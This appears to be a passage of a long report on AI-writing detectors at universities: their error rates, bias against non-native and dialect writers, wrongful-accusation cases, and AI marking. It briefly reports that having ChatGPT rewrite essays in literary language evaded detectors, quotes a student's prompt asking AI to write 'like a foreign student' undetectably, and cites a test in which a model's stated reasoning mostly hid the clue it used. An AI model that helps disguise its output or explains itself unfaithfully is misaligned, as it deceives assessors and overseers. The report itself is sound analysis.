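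Human editing can also change a detector's result. Park and colleagues compared academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers before and after professional editing that left the arguments unchanged. The editing company banned AI rewriting, though editors could use AI tools to catch mechanical errors. After editing, the share of manuscripts flagged by MAGE, a classifier, fell by about 11 percentage points, while the share flagged by Fast-DetectGPT rose by about 5 points.

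Some detectors have a "mixed" label for text written by both people and AI, but using this label can add errors. In the 2020 essays that Isley and colleagues tested, counting high-confidence "mixed" results as AI use raised GPTZero's false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.8%.

Hao says that no general method can reliably identify texts that mix human and AI writing. That may now be too pessimistic, since NPR describes a study published in June 2026 in which Pangram detected AI use in 37 of 40 such academic papers. But a lecturer who knows that AI contributed to an essay still doesn't know whether it corrected the punctuation or supplied the argument.

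## Which students are wrongly flagged most often?

In a 2023 study, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by people writing in English as a second language. Later studies of better detectors found much smaller gaps between groups, and one found no gap when it tested a commercial detector on university admissions essays. Some free detectors still flag English learners noticeably more often than other students. Evidence on dialect speakers and disabled students is weak, and no study reviewed here tests neurodivergent students separately.

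### The 2023 study

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven widely used detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by US eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. All seven flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91.

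The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the others, so a language model found their words easier to predict. Liang and colleagues suspected that a limited vocabulary was the reason. To test this, they had ChatGPT change the word choices in both sets of essays:

| Essays | Change requested | Flagged before | Flagged after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TOEFL | Word choices more like a native speaker's | 61.2% | 11.8% |
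| US eighth grade | Simpler words, as if by a non-native writer | 5.2% | 56.7% |

The TOEFL result is better evidence than the result for the simplified American essays. ChatGPT had chosen some of the words in the American essays, so a detector that flagged them was partly right. ChatGPT had also chosen some of the words in the revised TOEFL essays, but the detectors flagged far fewer of them than before, which suggests they were responding to vocabulary and not to AI authorship. Liang and colleagues point out that non-native writers might therefore need AI to avoid being accused of using it.

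The same detectors were easy to evade. Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 31 college admissions essays, then asked it to rewrite them in more literary language. The detection rate fell from as much as 100% to at most 13%. Someone who wrote their own TOEFL essay was therefore over four times as likely to be flagged as someone who had ChatGPT write an admissions essay and then make it more literary.

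### Why the 61% figure doesn't apply to every detector

The two groups differed in more than their first language. The American writers were about 13 or 14, while TOEFL takers are usually applying to university, and the essays answered different questions. Kirichenko (2026) argues in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* that strict instructions, editorial rules and templates can make human writing look more machine-like. If so, the format of a TOEFL essay may account for some of the gap.

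Liang and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted for a machine-learning conference whose deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English isn't the native language had lower perplexity, meaning their wording was more predictable (p = 0.033 after allowing for the papers' review ratings). This comparison is fairer because all the authors were researchers writing for the same conference. But it measures only predictability, and the country where someone is based is a rough guide to their first language.

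Liang and colleagues also note that most of the detectors used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and that newer models might give different results. They describe their samples as relatively small.

*Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) points out that Turnitin's detector wasn't among the seven. Turnitin reported no bias against non-native writers in its own tests, which used larger collections of longer texts. A company's test of its own product is weak evidence, but the study of those seven detectors doesn't contradict Turnitin's result.

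### Simple words and correct grammar

Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, remeasured the same TOEFL and American essays with a newer model, Llama 3.2. The TOEFL essays were still more predictable, with a typical perplexity of about 12, compared with 20 for the American essays, so the difference is not specific to GPT-2.

In Czech, the researchers found the opposite. They compared 450 essays by people who had studied Czech for at least two years with 450 essays by native-speaking schoolchildren. The learners' essays were less predictable, with a typical perplexity of about 32, compared with 24 for the children's.

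Al Ali and colleagues think that learners' small vocabulary makes the next word in their writing easier to predict, while their grammar mistakes make it harder. Czech words change form in many ways, so learners have more chances to make mistakes, and these seem to outweigh the effect of a small vocabulary.

If that is right, learners' writing may become more predictable as they improve. Essays by proficient learners of Czech had a typical perplexity of about 19, well below that of the larger group. This is weak evidence, because the proficient group had only 29 essays and the researchers didn't follow anyone over time.

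Al Ali and colleagues tested three kinds of Czech detector, including a commercial one, and found no systematic bias against non-native writers. For the simplest detector, which checks only which words a text contains, the type of text mattered far more than the writer's first language. It flagged 8.7% of the learners' essays and 6.2% of the children's, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but it flagged 80% of 1,655 thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Its developers had trained it mostly on newspapers, magazines and books.

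The professional editing study by Park and colleagues also suggests that better English can look more like AI writing. After human editors corrected academic manuscripts and other documents by non-native writers, all four detectors that rely directly on word probabilities gave the documents slightly higher AI scores. Scores tended to rise more when the editors had made more changes. In the 2023 study, by contrast, ChatGPT's changes to the TOEFL essays led to fewer flags. This may be because the editors mainly removed mistakes, which made the text more predictable, while ChatGPT added less common words.

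The same editing had the opposite effect on other detectors' scores. The average score from the classifier MAGE fell by 0.03 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for the most lightly edited fifth of the documents and by 0.21 for the most heavily edited fifth. Paying for proofreading could therefore raise a student's risk of being wrongly flagged by one detector and lower it with another.

Park and colleagues had 135,389 pairs of documents but none by native speakers, so their false positive rates of 0% to 100% can't show whether detectors treat non-native writers worse. The rates also depend on the researchers' decision to convert 13 kinds of score to one scale and flag everything above 0.5. Four detectors flagged nearly every document, perhaps mainly because 0.5 was a bad threshold for them. The study didn't test any commercial detectors, and one of its three authors works for Wordvice, the company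 that edited the documents.

### English learners and free detectors

In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (2025), Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues at the security company Pindrop tested 16 publicly available detectors on 41,743 essays by US pupils in grades 6 to 12. About a quarter of the essays were by pupils still learning English.

Twelve of the 16 detectors gave English learners' essays higher AI scores, on average, than other pupils' essays. Most of the gaps were small, with a median of about 0.01, but three detectors had gaps of more than 0.13. The table shows those three and the three most accurate detectors. Accuracy here means how often a detector would score a randomly chosen AI essay above a randomly chosen human one, so guessing would get 50%.

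| Detector | Extra AI score for English learners | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeTeCtive (MAGE version) | 0.180 | 48% |
| Ghostbuster | 0.143 | 67% |
| ZipPy | 0.135 | 26% |
| Binoculars | 0.010 | 91% |
| Glimpse | 0.047 | 95% |
| Desklib | 0.001 | 99% |

Two of the three detectors with the largest gaps did worse than guessing, so a university would have no good reason to use them on anyone. Across all 16, the more accurate detectors tended to make errors that were less closely tied to pupils' backgrounds and essay features (a correlation of −0.49). This suggests that universities don't have to choose between accuracy and fairness.

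Stowe and colleagues also found that seven detectors flagged non-White English learners significantly more often than other pupils, while only one did so for White English learners. They conclude that the burden falls mainly on non-White learners. But the sample included 9,443 essays by non-White learners and only 1,221 by White learners. The same gap is much harder to confirm in a smaller group, so the group sizes may explain some of the contrast.

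The study doesn't show how often a university would wrongly flag its students. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it missed AI essays about as often as it flagged human ones. A university that worries about false accusations would normally choose a threshold that flags fewer human essays.

The threshold can also affect how fair a detector is. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four free detectors, including Desklib, on texts by different groups. The three researchers work for Superhuman, which makes the writing assistant Grammarly. The paper doesn't define its measures clearly, but it seems to report the share of human texts that each detector recognised as human. If so, Desklib wrongly flagged 23% of English learners' essays and 15% of other pupils' essays.

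Stowe and colleagues found almost no gap for Desklib, even though they took essays from the same collection as Basu and colleagues. This is probably because Stowe and colleagues adjusted the threshold using student essays, while Basu and colleagues left it at the default. A detector that treats groups equally in a published test may therefore treat them unequally under a university's own settings.

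### Dialect, race and disability

Basu and colleagues also compared short messages in different kinds of English. On the same reading of their results, the detectors wrongly flagged these shares of human-written messages:

| Kind of English | Desklib | E5 | Radar | ZipPy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard American | 65% | 3% | 28% | 1% |
| African American | 80% | 29% | 48% | 2% |
| Singlish (colloquial Singaporean) | 74% | 65% | 75% | 2% |

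All four detectors flagged African American English more often than standard American English, although the difference for ZipPy was tiny. The messages were tweets and texts, and some detectors made many errors even on standard English, so the results can't be applied to essays. The three sets of messages also came from different collections and may have differed in topic and length.

The results for race in school essays don't match the dialect results. Stowe and colleagues found that most detectors were slightly less likely to flag essays by Black pupils than essays by everyone else, and slightly more likely to flag essays by Asian and Pacific Islander pupils. Not all Black pupils speak African American English, and those who do may not use it in a school essay.

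Family income had no consistent effect either. Several detectors were more likely to flag pupils from better-off families, while others were more likely to flag poorer pupils. Gender differences were usually small.

The closest evidence on neurodivergent students, such as those who are autistic or have ADHD or dyslexia, comes from a label in the school essays that Basu and colleagues used. It shows only whether a pupil had a disability of any kind:

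| Pupils | Desklib | E5 | Radar | ZipPy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a disability | 19% | 81% | 35% | 74% |
| Without a disability | 16% | 63% | 34% | 85% |

E5 wrongly flagged disabled pupils' essays much more often than other pupils' essays, ZipPy flagged them less often, and the other two detectors showed little difference. Even a consistent gap would be weak evidence about autism or dyslexia, because the disability label also covers other conditions. Hao warns about unusual writing styles in general, and detectors may wrongly flag neurodivergent students more often, but the evidence here can't confirm that they do. A proper test would need essays written before ChatGPT and each writer's diagnosis.

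### Commercial detectors

Commercial detectors make far fewer errors than most free ones. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and a free RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 text. The test included 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, reviews and résumés.

The research organisation Epoch AI later tested newer versions of the three commercial detectors, as available in June 2026. It used 495 passages by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before ChatGPT. The table shows the false positive rates from both tests, with a range where results varied between types of text:

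| Detector | Everyday texts (2025 test) | Established writers (2026 test) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram | 0% to 0.8% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 0% to 2.4% | 0% |
| Originality.ai | 0% to 2.2% | 1% to 10% |
| RoBERTa | 31% to 78% | Not tested |

The gap between the free RoBERTa detector and the commercial ones is larger than the gap between TOEFL and American essays in the 2023 study. A student's risk can therefore depend more on the university's detector than on the student's first language.

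In their 2025 test, Jabarian and Imas favored all four detectors by choosing the best threshold for each detector and type of text using the same passages they then tested it on. For Pangram, the best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A lecturer who uses one setting for every essay might get worse results.

Epoch AI used the default settings, which is more realistic. Even so, zero errors in 495 passages is consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 0.6%. The rate could be somewhat higher because each author supplied five passages and may have written them all in a similar style. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 passages (4%), 16 of which were fiction.

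Unlike those two tests, the admissions-essay study by Isley and colleagues used student essays and compared native and non-native writers. In the three application rounds before ChatGPT, GPTZero labelled almost no essays as AI-written. But counting "mixed" results raised its false positive rate for the 2020 essays from 0.1% to 0.8%, so a university that treats "mixed" as evidence of cheating would wrongly flag about eight times as many essays.

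Isley and colleagues found no evidence that GPTZero's false positive rate was higher for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test such as TOEFL. This is the most relevant result here for universities because it involves a commercial detector and adults writing for a university. It rules out a gap like the one in the 2023 study, at least for this detector and these applicants. However, applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than many first-year students, and the researchers report the finding in a footnote without figures for each group.

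Small differences are also hard to detect when errors are rare. To have an 80% chance of telling a 1% false positive rate from a 2% one, researchers would need about 2,300 human-written essays from each group. To tell 0.1% from 0.2%, they would need over 23,000 from each. The admissions study had about 37,000 essays, and only those from before ChatGPT could be used for this test. GPTZero could therefore wrongly flag one group twice as often as another without the difference showing up in the study, although at these rates that would mean only one extra false flag for every 1,000 essays.

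Since ChatGPT's release, GPTZero has flagged international applicants much more often than US applicants. In the 2025 round, it flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of US applicants. Given the earlier results, most of this gap probably reflects greater use of AI. A university therefore needs essays it knows are human-written to measure bias. It can't do so by comparing the groups' flag rates, because the groups may use AI at different rates.

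Hao, the ETS researcher, argues that carefully developed detectors need not disadvantage non-native writers. Standardised tests are unusually well suited to building such a detector because the questions are known in advance and supervised test-takers supply many human-written essays for training and checking it. University coursework has many more topics and formats, and few recent essays that are certain to be free of AI, so a detector that is fair on a standardised test may not be fair on coursework.

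### Which claims apply to which detectors?

*The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review concerned with medical students, still reports a high median false positive rate for non-native writers, 55.7% compared with 3.2% for native speakers across six studies. The review concludes that a non-native student is about 17 times as likely as a native speaker to be falsely accused over a single submission. But detectors' error rates vary so much that a median across studies can't describe any particular detector, and a flag leads to an accusation only if someone acts on it.

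The evidence supports different claims for different tools:

| Detectors | What the evidence supports |
| --- | --- |
| The seven tested in 2023 | They flagged most of a small set of TOEFL essays |
| Free detectors tested on school essays | A few were much harsher on English learners, but the most accurate showed small gaps when researchers adjusted the threshold |
| GPTZero | It rarely flagged human writing, with no gap found for international master's applicants |
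| Pangram and Originality.ai | They made few errors on most published and everyday writing, but the tests didn't compare groups of writers |
| Turnitin | The company reported no bias against non-native writers, but no independent test here compares groups |

The missing evidence on Turnitin matters because universities already use it to check students' work. A low error rate for Pangram or GPTZero, or a high one for an old free detector, doesn't show how accurate or fair Turnitin is.

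## What happens to students who are wrongly accused?

An honest student accused of using AI may lose marks, spend months under investigation and still be unable to prove they wrote the essay. Some clear their names on appeal, but nobody knows how many don't. Courts and complaints bodies that sided with students have usually done so because the university handled the case badly, and have rarely had to decide whether the student used AI.

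### From a flag to a penalty

A case usually starts with a detector score or a lecturer's suspicion. The lecturer may talk to the student and then report the case to an integrity officer or panel that decides whether the student broke the rules. Penalties range from a workshop to expulsion. The student can appeal within the university and then, in some cases, go to court or to an outside complaints body.

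The panel usually only has to decide that misconduct is more likely than not to have happened. Guidance from the University of Bath calls this standard of proof the balance of probabilities, and American universities often call it a preponderance of the evidence.

In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, the judge, Marber (2026), describes a case at Adelphi University in New York State that went wrong at several of these steps. Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, submitted a history essay in November 2024 after getting help from a tutor in the university's support programme. The professor gave it zero after Turnitin's detector scored it as 100% AI-generated. According to Newsday, the essay also seemed "too advanced" for a first-year student.

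Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors, both of which gave the essay a 0% chance of being AI-written. In December, the academic integrity officer told him that the professor had found him responsible and that he had to attend a plagiarism workshop. The professor wrote to Newby the next day that he had expected the officer's team to decide, so each had apparently left the decision to the other. Newby appealed to the same officer, who rejected the appeal two days later.

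Newby sued, and on 28 January 2026 Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from his record. The professor's email had undermined the accusation, and the officer had ignored the detector results that favoured Newby. Adelphi had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice and let the same person issue the decision and handle the appeal. Marber didn't rule on whether Newby had used AI or whether Turnitin's detector works.

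### Why it's hard to disprove AI use

A panel judging an accusation of AI use has no source to compare with the essay, unlike in a plagiarism case. Jonathan Bailey, a plagiarism expert quoted in The College Fix's *Plagiarism expert warns of AI false positives following Adelphi University lawsuit*, calls detectors "black boxes" for this reason.

The student therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, all of which has gaps:

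- Notes and drafts show how an essay developed, but many students don't keep them, and a cheat could create them afterwards.
- A search history can't rule out the use of AI on another device. Australian Catholic University (ACU) nevertheless asked accused students for their complete internet search histories, according to Dataconomy.
- A low score from a second detector may show only that the detectors disagree.
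- A viva, which is an oral exam about the work, tests whether the student understands it. An honest student may have forgotten the details months later, while one who used AI can study the essay beforehand.

Students can also get into trouble for how they defend themselves. eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026) describes a spring 2024 exam at Yale's business school that banned AI. A teaching assistant singled out one of the 72 exams, partly because it was unusually long. A professor then ran it through GPTZero, which rated several answers as likely AI-written. The professor also found that one answer overlapped substantially with ChatGPT's answer to the same question. The teaching team doubted that anyone could write so much polished text in four hours, but didn't test this.

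The student, Thierry Rignol, denied using AI. Yale repeatedly asked him for the Word file behind the PDF he had submitted. At his hearing in November, Rignol explained that he had written the exam in Apple Pages, and he sent the Pages file within about an hour. That evening the committee found him liable for "not being forthcoming", a separate offence, and Yale suspended him for a year. The committee decided only later that month that he had broken the exam rules, and it gave him an F.

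Rignol sued in February 2025, and by August 2026 the case was still far from trial, so nobody has established whether the accusation was false. One judge asked why a cooperative person wouldn't have told Yale that he had used a different program. Rignol also argues that GPTZero is biased against non-native English speakers like him. The admissions-essay study described earlier found no such bias, although timed exam answers are a different kind of writing.

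### An expulsion that stood

Five days after the Adelphi ruling, the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld a much harsher penalty, the expulsion of Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics at the University of Minnesota. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that Yang took an exam in August 2024 that allowed course materials but not AI. The four graders became suspicious, and one entered the questions into an AI program and saw similarities with Yang's answers.

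Yang denied the allegation and chose a formal hearing, where an advocate represented him and both sides questioned witnesses. The panel unanimously concluded that he had more likely than not used AI, and expelled him. It relied on the graders' ability to recognise AI writing rather than on detector evidence, and also pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistencies in Yang's testimony.

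In an earlier incident, according to TechSpot, Yang handed in homework containing the instruction "make it more casual, like a foreign student write but no ai". He said he had used AI only to check his English, and the university gave him a warning. A stray instruction like this is closer to the evidence in a plagiarism case, because everyone can see it and argue about what it means.

The Adelphi and Minnesota rulings are compatible because Yang had the kind of hearing that Newby was denied. According to the law firm LCW, a federal court also found in October 2025 that the university had treated Yang fairly. The appeals court asked whether substantial evidence supported the panel's decision, which is easier to show than that the decision was right. A panel can expel an honest student even after following a fair procedure, and a careless panel's finding of cheating can be correct.

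### Complaints in England and Wales

Students in England and Wales can take an unresolved complaint to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). On 15 July 2025 the OIA published summaries of six complaints about alleged AI use, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025). Five of them, from OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*, show how differently such cases can end:

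| Student | Evidence of AI use | Result of the complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student with autism | Detector report; comparison with earlier essays | Upheld |
| International student A | Turnitin score; viva | Upheld |
| International student B | Turnitin score; viva | Partly upheld |
| Postgraduate | Turnitin score; false references | Settled, with the university to reconsider |
| Dissertation student | The student's own admission in a viva | Rejected |

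The first case comes closest to a confirmed wrongful finding. The university gave the student zero, although the student had described their planning and notes. The detector had previously flagged another of the student's essays, and the university had accepted that the student hadn't used AI for that one. The panel did read the essay, but compared it with earlier work that it hadn't fully shared with the student. After the OIA upheld the complaint, the university reconsidered and found no misconduct.

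Student A's university relied on the viva alone. The OIA found that the university had shared none of its evidence beforehand and hadn't let the student explain how they had worked on the assignment. The student had used the writing assistant Grammarly and believed this was allowed because English wasn't their first language.

Student B's university said that the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase. The OIA read the transcript and found that the student had talked about using Google to look up synonyms. The university also hadn't considered whether the detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. But the OIA accepted a separate finding that another person had given the student too much help.

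The postgraduate blamed the false references on poor record-keeping and supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The OIA was concerned that the university hadn't explained why it rejected this evidence.

The dissertation student had admitted using AI without declaring it, and complained about getting no credit for being honest. The OIA found that the university had made its rules clear, considered a suitable range of evidence and chosen a proportionate penalty.

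An upheld complaint doesn't prove that a student is innocent, because the OIA normally asks the university to look at the case again. In the United States, *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports that a University of Houston-Downtown student successfully appealed against an F for allegedly submitting AI-generated work. A successful appeal doesn't prove innocence either, since a university may grant it only because it can't prove its case.

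### How often does it happen?

No general count of wrongful findings exists, because researchers would have to know who wrote each essay, and the university and the student disagree about that.

The largest set of figures concerns ACU, which disputes it. Bergin (2025) reports that ACU accused about 6,000 students of misconduct in 2024 and that many had done nothing wrong. NDTV reports nearly 6,000 cases, 90% of them related to AI. An ACU deputy vice-chancellor called the figures "substantially overstated" and said the university had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigation, according to Y94's *University Wrongly Accused Students Of AI Cheating Using Flawed AI Detection Software* (2025).

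If there were 6,000 referrals, a quarter would be 1,500 dismissed cases. This isn't an estimate of how many honest students ACU accused of using AI, because it covers every kind of misconduct. Some of the dismissed cases may also involve students who did use AI but left too little evidence, and some of the cases that weren't dismissed may involve honest students who couldn't disprove the charge.

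Complaints to outside bodies are an even poorer guide. The OIA says in its *Casework note* that it receives few complaints about AI, while universities report a growing number of cases. It suggests that students may be less likely to complain after a light penalty.

### What an accusation costs

Most evidence of the consequences comes from individual cases. A final-year nursing student at ACU was applying for graduate jobs when the university accused her of using AI. Y94 reports that such investigations lasted six months and left "results withheld" on students' transcripts. An employer could easily read that as a warning, so a student can lose a job offer before the university decides the case.

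A judge refused to let Rignol return to Yale in time to graduate with his classmates, according to Poets&Quants for Execs' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student’s AI-Linked Suspension*. Even if he eventually wins his case, he will have missed that graduation.

International students may also lose the right to stay in the country. Yang lost his student visa because he was expelled, according to Gizmodo's *Minnesota Grad Student Expelled for Allegedly Using AI Is Suing School*. The risk depends on the penalty and the student's circumstances. Law360's *Judge Won’t Enjoin Suspension In Yale Student AI Cheating Case* (2025) reports that the judge in the Yale case found that lifting the suspension wouldn't affect Rignol's visa status. No study reviewed here counts how many students have lost visas this way.

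News reports can exaggerate the harm. In 2023, several articles said that a class at Texas A&M University-Commerce had failed and been refused diplomas over suspected AI use. The university replied that nobody had failed or been barred from graduating, although some students had received a temporary "incomplete" grade.

Researchers writing for the University of Technology Sydney (2026) asked 771 students at two Australian universities whether they had ever faced a misconduct investigation, and report that accused students experience extreme anxiety. The survey covered misconduct in general, so not all of these students were accused of using AI, and some were presumably guilty. Students who haven't been accused worry too. The FE News article mentioned earlier reports that 75% of UK students face "AI detector anxiety", though this figure doesn't measure how many were ever flagged.

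Honest students may start writing worse so their work looks more human. A tutor quoted by UMSU, the University of Melbourne's student union, points out that small inconsistencies suggest a human author, yet careful writers try to remove them. Other students may turn to AI to avoid being falsely flagged, a risk raised in the 2023 detector study. Nobody knows how common either reaction is.

### Can a score count as proof?

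A Newcastle University blog post argues that a detector score alone can never prove misconduct on the balance of probabilities, and that students can't properly answer a score that comes without reasons. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* calls on universities to stop using detection as their main evidence until the tools have been independently validated.

The first claim is too strong if taken literally. In the earlier example, 81% of flags were correct when AI had written 5% of the essays, which is enough for "more likely than not", but only 45% were correct when AI had written 1%. A panel rarely knows whether 5% or 1% is closer to the share in its own case, or how often the detector makes mistakes on people who write like the accused student.

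Even if the 81% figure were reliable, it would be a troubling basis for punishment. It would apply equally to every flagged student, so a university that punished them all would knowingly punish the 19% who were honest. The university would also have no reason to listen to any flagged student. A hearing is supposed to find out something about the particular student, and the OIA puts the burden of doing so on the university.

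Defenders of detection claim only that a score can justify a conversation or count alongside other evidence. In a reader's comment on HEPI's *Rigour and warmth are not a trade-off*, Amanda McCrory accepts that a score may be a legitimate reason to inquire, as long as students don't then have to prove their innocence. ICAI, an academic integrity organisation, recommends an essay by Anna Mills on why she still uses detection alongside many other strategies.

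A flag can lead to the discovery of actual AI use. *Dartmouth provost resigns after AI detector flags his writing* (Williams, 2026) reports that a faculty committee found the college's provost had used AI to meaningfully alter his writing and hadn't been forthcoming about it.

This more modest position is reasonable if asking questions does the student little harm, but much harder to defend if the university withholds results for six months while it asks them. The other evidence also has to be independent of the score. A lecturer who has just seen "100% AI" may find an essay's neat structure suspicious because of the score. Formal, polished prose may also both raise a detector's score and make a lecturer suspicious, so a panel that adds the lecturer's suspicion to the score may be counting the same evidence twice. An invented reference is better evidence because anyone can look for the source,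 although the postgraduate's case shows that the university still needs to answer the student's explanation properly.

Lecturers' suspicions can be less reliable than a good detector. Suppose a class submits 1,000 essays, 50 of them written by AI, and lecturers suspect 60% of the AI essays and 10% of the honest ones. They would suspect 30 AI essays and 95 honest ones, so about three-quarters of those suspected would be innocent. These numbers are invented, and no study reviewed here measures how often lecturers wrongly suspect their own students. But in the OpRaise focus groups, staff and students struggled to tell AI comments from an examiner's when the comments were the same length.

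Some lecturers also use unreliable tests for AI writing. The Texas dispute began when a professor asked ChatGPT whether it had written his students' assignments and believed the answer, according to KETR's *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023). He later reversed his position.

The Minnesota panel's belief that its graders could spot AI writing therefore supports its decision less than the irrelevant sources and Yang's inconsistent testimony do. Honest students are still at risk if a lecturer's instinct replaces the detector. The OIA asks universities to consider whether their assumptions about AI use are biased against students who are disabled or whose first language isn't English, and a lecturer can make biased assumptions without using a detector.

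## What do universities owe students, and which changes reduce the harm?

Universities owe students marks they can question, accusations based on evidence they can see, and a person who is responsible for both. Supervised assessment gives the best evidence of what a student can do alone, but timed exams disadvantage some disabled students. Universities can easily stop using detector scores as evidence, which would remove one source of false accusations, though lecturers can still suspect the wrong students. People should keep deciding final marks, at least while AI marks match examiners' marks only moderately well.

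### Who suffers from the mistakes?

Every method of marking essays or checking who wrote them makes mistakes, and it matters which students are harmed. Suppose two detectors each wrongly flag 2% of honest students. The first flags 2% of every group, while the second flags 1% of native speakers and 6% of non-native speakers, who make up a fifth of the students. Both wrongly flag the same number of students, but with the second detector, 60% of them are non-native speakers.

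A defender of the software could reply that people are biased too, and that unequal errors may still leave everyone better off. Suppose a third detector wrongly flags 0.1% of native speakers and 0.3% of non-native speakers. Honest non-native speakers are three times as likely to be flagged as honest native speakers, but they are still much safer than with the detector that wrongly flags 2% of everyone. Rejecting the third detector for the sake of equality would be perverse. A better test than equal error rates is how the worst-affected group fares under each available method, including lecturers' own judgement.

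Even if a detector has the same false positive rate for two groups of students, a flag is more likely to be false in the group that uses AI less. Honest students in both groups are equally likely to be flagged, but, as shown earlier, a larger share of flags is false when AI wrote fewer of the essays. If a panel treats all flags alike, a larger share of its accusations against the group that uses AI less will be wrong.

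### A reason the student can challenge

A student who gets a disappointing mark can ask the examiner to explain it. In *The ethics of deploying Large Language Models in high-stakes automarking*, Morley and Walland (2025) doubt that AI can give a trustworthy explanation. They work for Cambridge University Press & Assessment, which runs school exams. They imagine a supervisor who sees that an AI marker is getting some test scripts wrong but can't find out why.

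Researchers can find out which words affected a mark by changing them and measuring the difference, but this doesn't show how the model weighed the words in combination. They can also search inside the model for the concepts it uses, but this takes expertise and a lot of computing power and gives only a partial picture. Asking the model for its reasons is easy, but it may give a believable explanation that has little to do with how it reached the mark. Morley and Walland cite an Anthropic test in which a model used a clue to answer questions, but on one set its written reasoning mentioned the clue only about 30% of the time. That model dates from early 2025, so newer ones may do better or worse.

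Morley and Walland trust human examiners more than AI because exam boards train examiners, check their marking and have team leaders who can ask them to justify a mark. They accept that human examiners are black boxes too, since nobody fully understands how the mind works and people overestimate how well they understand each other.

That argument is good for exam boards but weaker for a university essay that one lecturer marks alone. Lecturers can also invent tidy reasons after choosing a mark, but a student can still challenge a bad reason. If the lecturer says the essay ignores the main objection and the objection is on page three, a second marker can see the mistake. The same is true of a reason written by AI, as long as someone with the power to change the mark has to check it. Students therefore need a checkable reason and a real appeal more than an account of how the examiner or the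 model arrived at the mark.

A detector score fails this test because it gives the student nothing to check. Hao describes a method that does better when the essay questions are fixed in advance. The university can generate about 200 AI essays for each question and look for long passages that match passages in the student's essay. The student and the panel can then read both texts, as in a plagiarism case. This works only for a small number of set questions, and some overlap may come from the wording of the question.

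Panels can explain their decisions better even without new technology. In its *Casework note complaints relating to AI and academic misconduct*, the OIA asks decision-makers to give clear reasons. If they compare an essay with the student's earlier work, they should say which pieces they used, so that the student can explain any difference.

### A person who answers for the result

Software can't be disciplined for a careless decision or apologise for it, so someone at the university has to be responsible. The University of Cambridge programme behind the OpRaise study, ai@cam, recommends that people always keep authority over final marks.

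Human oversight of AI marking may mean very little. An opinion article in FE News warns that it can exist "in theory but not in practice", and asks how staff will resolve disagreements with the AI. A lecturer who sees a suggested mark of 62 before opening the essay may well give a mark near 62, and one who has only a minute to approve each mark has little time to reach a different one.

Markers can protect their judgement by marking each answer before they see the AI's comment. Teaching assistants did this in the Princeton trial described earlier, and the comments still helped them find some mistakes they had missed. However, this order doesn't save any marking time. Universities that want AI to cut marking costs will have to give up some of the independent reading that makes a human mark valuable.

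### The "social contract"

Students may object to AI marking even if it is accurate. In the OpRaise focus groups, staff and students called human marking and feedback fundamental to the "social contract" of higher education. Students put effort into an essay and expect someone qualified to read it. Many said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. Talmi, who led the study, said in an article by ai@cam (2026) that assessment helps students "feel seen". *AI grading risks ‘homogenised’ university marking, Cambridge study warns* (Scottish Legal News) reports that staff feared relying on AI would weaken trust, motivation and their own professional judgement.

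Only 11 students took part in the groups, so "many" means a handful of people at most. Participants also struggled to recognise AI comments, but this doesn't defeat the objection. For example, someone who learns that a chatbot wrote a friend's letter of condolence may feel cheated even if it was well written.

A more serious reply is that human marking often breaks the contract already. It can be slow, inconsistent and biased, and the focus groups themselves said current practice isn't perfect. A student who waits six weeks for two lines of comment hasn't really been "seen". If AI did the routine marking, lecturers could spend the time talking to students about their work, but a university short of money might cut their hours instead. A university that makes this argument should say in advance how much of the saved time will go back to students.

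Students' reasonable expectations also depend on what the university promised them. The House of Lords Library's *Is AI weakening the value of a university degree?* (2026) describes the London School of Innovation, which now offers master's degrees taught mostly by AI tutors. Students there know this when they enrol, but a university that introduces AI marking halfway through a degree changes the terms after students have committed.

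### Whose essay is it?

Corsi and colleagues report that students in the OpRaise study gave informed consent for researchers to use their essays. Students on an ordinary course rarely get that choice, because refusing a detector or an AI marker could mean refusing to be assessed. Some essays contain sensitive material, such as a nursing student's reflections on a hospital placement. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that exam answers and examiners' comments on them are personal data.

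Consent may be the wrong standard for deciding how a university can use student essays. The university has to process essays to mark them, and consent means little when students can't refuse. It may also have sent essays to a plagiarism-checking company for years. But the need to mark essays justifies only the uses that assessment requires, which don't include a company training its next product on them or a lecturer pasting them into a personal chatbot account. To prevent these uses, a university can sign a contract with the company that bans reuse and sets a deletion date, and give staff an approved tool.

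### Rules for staff and rules for students

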